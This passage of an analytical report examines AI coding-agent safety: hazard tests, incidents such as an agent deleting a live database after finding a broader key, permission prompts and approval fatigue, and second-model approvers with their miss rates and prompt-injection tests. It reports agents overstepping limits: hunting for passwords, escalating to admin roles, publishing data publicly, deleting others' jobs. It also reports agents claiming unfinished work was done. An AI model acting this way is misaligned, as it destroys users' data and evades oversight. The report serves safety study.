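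*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, June 2026) tested an agent in conditions closer to normal work. It took 40 ordinary computer tasks that the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and added hazards to the computer without changing the instructions. This produced 45 tasks, each of which still had a safe solution. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that the agent should keep.

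The agent completed all 45 tasks but did something unsafe in 17 of them (37.8%), which a test that checked only for completion would have missed. It did worst on tasks where the danger was overwriting or deleting data. With only 45 tasks, the margin of error on the unsafe rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

A second model that reviewed each action before it ran made little difference. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. The reviewer often misjudged the same hazards as the agent. In a separate test of 324 actions, it had judged 79.9% correctly overall, but only half of the 58 that came from tasks with added hazards.

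A failure rate this high is compatible with accidents being rare, because most tasks don't contain a trap. The overall rate is the chance that a task contains a hazard, multiplied by the chance that the agent falls for it:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{unsafe action} \mid \text{hazard})$$

If one task in 1,000 contained a hazard like those in OSGuard, and the agent mishandled 37.8% of these hazards, about one task in 2,600 would end badly. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the true one will vary a lot between users. A computer with live passwords in stray files and test folders linked to real data has more hazards than a tidy one, so its owner can reduce the accident rate by cleaning it up, without changing the agent.

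### Controls that need nobody's attention

Four kinds of control keep working when nobody is watching. They would have helped in different ways:

| Control | PocketOS database | 48,000 files | Television season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A staging-only token could not have deleted the live volume | An account without the right to change live files would have blocked the script | Unknown, as the access used is unclear |
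| Sandbox | Could have kept the stored token out of reach | Could have kept the live files out of reach | Unknown |
| Separate backup | Would have shortened the outage | Would have restored all but the latest work | Would have saved the edit |
| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed an immediate undo | Would have helped only if it also covered deletions by scripts | Would have helped if someone noticed in time |

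Narrow credentials follow the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its job requires. Someone has to create a separate token for each job, choose its limits and replace it when it expires. The agent also becomes less useful, because it will sometimes have to wait for a person when it lacks a permission it needs.

PocketOS also shows how this control can fail. Its agent ran into an access problem and went looking for another key. Narrower credentials would cause more of these problems, so they protect much less if the agent can find a broader key. Railway now has a connection for agents in which the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share, and gets short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes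 it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whatever actions it attempts. In the September case, a sandbox containing only copies would have left the 614 junctions pointing to nothing. The tests may have needed the live data, though, which would explain the junctions. Read-only access would have let the agent read the live files but not delete them. This setup needs extra disk space for anything the tests change, and a person has to move the finished work out of the sandbox. If the agent has no internet access, it also can't install software or look anything up.

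For PocketOS, a sandbox alone would have helped less. An agent working on a system hosted at Railway must be able to contact Railway, so the protection would have depended on which tokens the sandbox contained. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, which involved OpenAI's agents.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete the backup too. PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared from view with the database, and the September developer's Git history was on the same computer as the files. Baude's copies were stored elsewhere. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* describes a Railway customer who, after reading about PocketOS, added another backup in addition to the standard ones.

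The interval between backups determines how much work an accident can destroy. If a deletion is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval, or half a day's work with daily backups. PocketOS would have lost three months of data had it needed to rely on the copy it could find. More frequent backups take more storage, and somebody has to test that they can be restored. If one restoration in ten fails, one backup reduces the expected loss by 90% and two reduce it by 99%, provided no single fault or command can ruin both.

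Even a good backup doesn't prevent disruption before the data is restored. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers came to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Delayed deletion could have prevented this too, because the data stays in place during a waiting period in which the owner can cancel the deletion. On the reversibility scale that Waghmare and Sufi use, the delay moves a deletion from R3 or R4 to R1 until the waiting period ends.

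Abdelwahab had described Railway's version of this in February, two months before the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs and also to the backups. Abdelwahab describes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway also lets users collect changes and review them before any take effect, but this only helps if someone reads them.

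The delay also has drawbacks. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway told a customer who wanted a volume gone, in an automated reply, that nobody, including its staff, could shorten the 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent reading the same list could easily do the same. Somebody also has to notice an unwanted deletion before the delay ends. Crane noticed the loss of PocketOS's database within minutes, but it happened on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, before many offices reopen.

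## Permission prompts: what people approve and what they catch

A permission prompt asks a person to approve one proposed action before it runs. Unlike a backup, it works only if that person reads the request and recognises the danger. Until August 2026 Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so Anthropic has records of how a very large number of people respond to such requests.

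### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve, which lets it act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

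Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. But they may interrupt more often for other reasons. They may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and their turns may run longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt each one. Most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The other common reasons, such as having received enough help already, were also unrelated to preventing damage.

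A survey of 203 developers provides little evidence that closer watching makes up for skipped approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Because the data are self-reported, they can't show how well developers watched their agents.

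Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that asks about design preferences can still guess wrong about which database it is deleting, as the PocketOS agent did.

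Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

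If the 0.8% figure is right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt its user about once in 125 actions, which would be a light burden. But Claude judged each action in isolation, so it often would have had no information about whether a backup existed.

### Do users hold agents back?

Most turns in Claude Code are short. The median stayed near 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, but the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

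Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest turns grew smoothly, and Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each new release if the models' abilities alone set their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate.

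The comparison with METR is the weakest part of this argument, and Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR counts human working time, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, 42 minutes covers about five hours of human work, and the gap disappears. A user who needs Claude to succeed more than half the time also has good reason to stop well short of five hours.

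The smooth growth is better evidence that something besides new models lengthened the turns, but the cause is unclear. Users may have gained trust, chosen bigger projects or benefited from product improvements. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so the measure depends partly on who is using the agent. The internal results could come from better models, which would both raise success and reduce interventions.

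Developers' reasons for intervening suggest much of their caution is justified. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. About 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. An overhang probably exists for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. For other work, a model's ability to finish a longer task isn't enough to show that its user should let it try unsupervised.

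### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Usage records show how often people approve actions but not how many dangerous ones they would catch. Anthropic tested this directly and reported the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts.

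Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command and the rest approved it. The refusal rate was 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to allow each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

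About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after they tired. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more hasty testers to begin with. Anthropic's article does not give the size of either group.

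The testers had little reason to protect the computer they were using, and some may have approved dangerous commands because the machine held nothing of value. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People guarding their own files would therefore probably refuse more than 13.6%, though nobody has measured how many more.

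The experiment could also have made the command easier to catch than a real overeager action, one that goes beyond what the user authorised. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the substituted command was unrelated to the work in progress, whereas real overeager actions often look like sensible next steps.

The experiment is more realistic because the dangerous command is rare. A developer may answer hundreds of prompts in ordinary work without meeting a harmful one, so one per session is, if anything, too many.

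Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment a week before auto mode became the default on several of its plans, and a low human score made that change easier to defend. The article contains no example of the commands and does not report how many harmless ones the testers refused. The testers are described as "professional testers" in the text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The difference matters because someone with little command-line experience might not recognise the danger. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant requests for confirmation lead to unsafe behaviour, but wanted independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

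If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking them to approve every action is hard to justify. In the earlier worked example, each check cost about 17 cents, but at that catch rate it would prevent less than 7 cents of expected damage. Checking only the riskiest tenth of actions would still prevent about 61 cents per check, or about 22 cents if people caught only 5% of dangerous commands. Clicking "approve" within two seconds costs only about 3 cents, so even careless checking can prevent more expected damage than it costs, but most of the harm would still occur.

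### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A few months earlier, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. Users refuse far more than 0.1% of prompts, presumably because they often dislike a command for reasons unrelated to safety.

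Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. Testers in the experiment refused the dangerous command about four and a half times as often, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, the testers' refusal rate was about 5%, close to that of ordinary users, so by then the danger seems to have made little difference to their answers. This comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people doing different work.

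Users reject plans far more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The way most agents display the two kinds of request supports that view. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much richer displays. Plans are also written in ordinary language and arrive before the agent has done any work, so rejecting one wastes little.

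The gap could be just as large without any extra care, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual choices and rejects a plan if it contains even one objectionable choice. For a plan with sixteen choices, the chance of rejection is:

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

That matches the observed rate. Users can also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach. The 39% therefore shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but not that they would notice a harmful step in the plan.

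### How much people catch when they expect trouble

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates, but in all of them harmful requests were common. The largest is a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught roughly two-thirds of them.

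Players let through only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk, while Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The commands differed, and the game probably attracted people with an interest in security. Still, the size of the gap suggests that many people can recognise a destructive command when they are looking for one, and that Anthropic's testers were not checking for dangerous commands.

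Players missed some subtler threats even when they were looking for threats. They approved 35.0% of commands that reached outside the task, for example to read stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs a script stored in another file, which in the game sent data to an outside address. The script was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players also blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files.

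In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

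Approvals varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it read recent bank transactions, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Many people may have approved the phone call because they liked the idea, which would not be an error. Excluding the call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

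| Study | Harmful or unrequested actions shown | Share refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | About 66% | 43% to 59% for three often-blocked commands |
| Yan, approving each action | 39% of actions | 59.6% | 5.9% |

Anthropic's study had by far the lowest result, and harmful commands were also much rarer in it than in the others. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity caused the gap, but older research on human monitoring gives reason to expect such an effect. The studies with frequent threats therefore probably overstate how much people can rely on prompts at work.

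Yan's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts would make people more careful. Another group of 35 first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt. Overall, the share of unrequested actions it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

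Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also placed some later recruits only in the rules group, which weakens the comparison. Still, showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them more selective, at least in one short session.

### When the prompt hides the problem

Some harmful actions are impossible to recognise from the permission prompt, however carefully someone reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a document lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the problem can be seen only from the earlier steps.

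Eighty volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of every step so far. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but explained how they were connected, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

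| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

The last column is calculated from the study's results using the earlier signal-detection formula. People with fuller displays refused more requests of every kind, but *d′* also rose, so they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones as well as stricter. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, plausible effects ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more.

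Better prompts also take longer to read. At these speeds, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes and 100 of the fullest ones about 55. A person who gets five prompts a day could easily read the fuller version, but for someone who gets hundreds, the extra detail would add to the fatigue. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

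### Does repeated approval wear down attention?

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered the permission questions said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

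In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in people's actual behavior. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from coding agents over about seven months of 2025. Pull request reviewers see finished code rather than a single command, so their decisions are slower and better informed than decisions at a permission prompt. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

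The reviewers also commented less on specific lines, averaging 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Comments tended to fall most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for the shift towards approval, but justified trust could produce a similar pattern. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, which may have improved their code, and reviewers have less to say about better code. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, which rules out smaller changes as the cause, but the study did not measure quality directly. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did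 not change.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent this. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review comes at the end of a task and has an obvious purpose, while a permission prompt interrupts the task. A developer may also expect to catch any problem later. That expectation is wrong for an action that deletes data or exposes a password, which may leave no trace in the code.

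Warnings about the risks may not help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more actions.

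### Ways around the prompt

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some of these sessions may run inside a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less risky, but Anthropic's figures do not separate them.

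Other users write allow rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands. Many rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any program written in Python, including one that deletes files. The user may still see prompts for the ordinary delete command and so believe that all deletions need approval.

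The security company UpGuard (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had posted publicly. Of these, 22.2% allowed the delete command `rm` with any target, 21.3% allowed `curl`, which can download or upload data, and 14.5% allowed any Python script. Only 1.1% had any rule that blocked an action. People who publish their settings may be less cautious than most, and a permission file doesn't show what else protects the computer.

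People may create these rules because they are tired of prompts, and the rules stay in effect afterward. When someone keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to stop asking about them, and the rule it proposes may cover every form of the command. Among 16 participants in the study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Because a click meant to dismiss a prompt then becomes a standing permission, *Let the Agent Do It?* advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

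Accidents happen both when permission prompts are bypassed and when they are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports the agent's actions ran on auto-approve, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect on the files clear. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how much riskier auto-approve is. But restoring the prompts would not have been enough in every case, because some users could not tell from the prompt what they were approving.

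## Replacing the human approver with a second model

A second AI model can answer permission prompts without getting tired of them. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for its Team plan. In a detailed account of the design published on March 25, 2026, Anthropic calls the second model a classifier, but "approver" is a plainer name.

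### Which actions the approver checks

Sending every action to a second model would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule | Runs at once |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | Runs at once |
| 3 | Everything else, including most typed commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere | Goes to the approver |

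Edits in tier 2 skip the check because developers normally keep a project under version control, so they can review and reverse changes later. Auto mode also suspends the broad allow rules that many users have written, such as one that permits any Python program, until the user leaves the mode. If those rules stayed in force, the approver would never receive the commands most capable of doing damage.

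Anthropic has added exceptions since March. According to the current manual, *Permission modes*, changes to certain protected files go to the approver even when a rule allows them. Claude Code normally asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project. No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder.

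### How the approver decides

A tier 3 action goes through one or two stages. The first is a fast filter, in which the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter lets the action through, it runs. If the filter flags it, the model gets the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally.

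The approver's instructions tell it to judge a command by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the approver should assess the script's contents. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order to fix it.

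The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could mislead the approver, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the results because they can include text from web pages and files, which may contain prompt injection. A separate scanner checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

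Anthropic also tried giving the approver other combinations of inputs. The approver did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received explanations and results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results from the approver makes some requests harder to check. If an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The approver would also have had trouble judging the script that deleted 48,000 files in September. It could have read the script, but not a listing of the test folder, so it might not have known that 614 of the subfolders led to live files.

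### Working through "clean up old branches"

A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Developers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a server, where colleagues may depend on them. In one of the incidents that Anthropic has logged internally, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it set about deleting branches from the server. With auto mode on, the same request should go like this:

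1. The agent lists the branches on the server. This changes nothing, so it runs at once.
2. The agent writes a command to delete every branch whose name fits a certain pattern. This is a tier 3 action, so Claude Code holds it.
3. The fast filter receives the user's request and the command, and flags the command.
4. The reasoning stage works out that the command would permanently delete shared branches. The request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the approver blocks the command.
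5. Claude Code sends the refusal and a reason back to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
6. The agent carries on. It could delete only local branches, or show the user the list and ask.

The user can lift a block like this by replying, but the approval must be specific. Under the current rules, the user has to name the branch when approving a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, so "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action, so the next force push needs another.

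A single refusal therefore doesn't stop the work. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary permission prompts return. Approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on. In March, an agent running from a script with nobody to ask would shut down at this point. Such an agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

Anthropic's log also describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other passwords. The PocketOS deletion started the same way. Another agent, told "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic has since described three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public site. Another tried to shut down processes across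 about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A third, while setting up read-only access to billing data, tried to take a role with full administrative control.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions: ordinary work by its own staff, real overeager actions from staff sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

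| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are overeager. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of those, along with about 850 harmless actions. With both stages, auto mode would stop about eight and only 40 harmless ones. The reasoning stage avoids about 800 interruptions for each additional overeager action it lets through, although that ratio depends on how common overeager actions are.

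Adding the second stage raises *d′* from about 2.9 to 3.6 by the earlier signal-detection formula, so the two stages together are better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, not just more lenient. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless actions came from different collections.

The 17% figure is also rough. It is based on nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which an approver may also find harder to catch.

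In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the approver would treat this as permission for a force push the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the approver treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

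An agent may also get more than one attempt. If the approver missed 17% of attempts at random, an agent that tried three versions of a forbidden action would get at least one through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the approver is likely to judge similar attempts in similar ways, and the agent has instructions not to try. Even so, more attempts mean more chances for a miss, so auto mode needs a limit on repeated refusals.

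Anthropic wrote in March that its auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully.

### The evidence for making it the default

In August, Anthropic published several comparisons to support its decision to make auto mode the default. In the most direct one, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, or 89%, and this rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. In the earlier worked example, blocking 89% would prevent about 45 cents of expected damage per action, compared with less than 7 cents for a person who caught 13.6%.

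Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so adding a tired human reviewer to auto mode would have helped very little in this experiment.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of auto mode. Anthropic described the commands as clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 overeager actions from March looked more like reasonable attempts to help. It also published the 89% catch rate without a new false-alarm rate, and an approver can catch more by blocking more. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one refusal, but that figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of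 the harmful commands through.

Evidence from real use is less conclusive. Anthropic had a model rate the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

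Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People who handle live databases might prefer manual approval, and they also have more to break. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Six serious cases would be 6% of 100 flagged manual sessions, but 2.4% of 250 flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not report how many sessions of each kind its safety systems had flagged, or what share of all sessions those were.

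Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the approver, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The approver's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

On a second set of attacks that Apollo kept private, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence of a real improvement, though some of the overall gain could have come from tuning the approver to the attacks Apollo had shared. The 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode misses in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses.

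Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test can't show how much the approver added.

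None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if they were all independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, and counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises that limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than auto mode. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop malicious code hidden in an ordinary-looking software package. Later work has tested approvers against agents instructed to evade them.

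Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, and they may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about agents. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, since people can split the same work into more of them. Fewer interruptions plausibly save time, but 25% is probably not a good estimate of how much.

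### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can act freely. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a website or change a file elsewhere. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the results inside OpenAI.

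In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore reduced the interruptions from 720 to three, in line with OpenAI's summary that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often.

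The two companies give their approvers different information. According to OpenAI's developer manual, *Auto-review*, the reviewer can read the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible progress updates, but not its private reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could look up who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. This access means the reviewer may also read hostile instructions or misleading explanations, which Anthropic's approver mostly avoids.

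Codex also stops sooner, ending the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may refuse it again. If Codex operates desktop programs through the screen, requests for access to an app still go to the user.

In artificial tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included those aimed at deleting or altering data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI invented its test cases, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

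The Trajectory Labs test compared the two products on the same attacks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex ran without restrictions and 5.83% with Auto-review. The safeguards had a much larger effect here than in the Claude results because GPT-5.6 Sol itself resisted fewer attacks. Anthropic commissioned the test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, so the gap may have changed.

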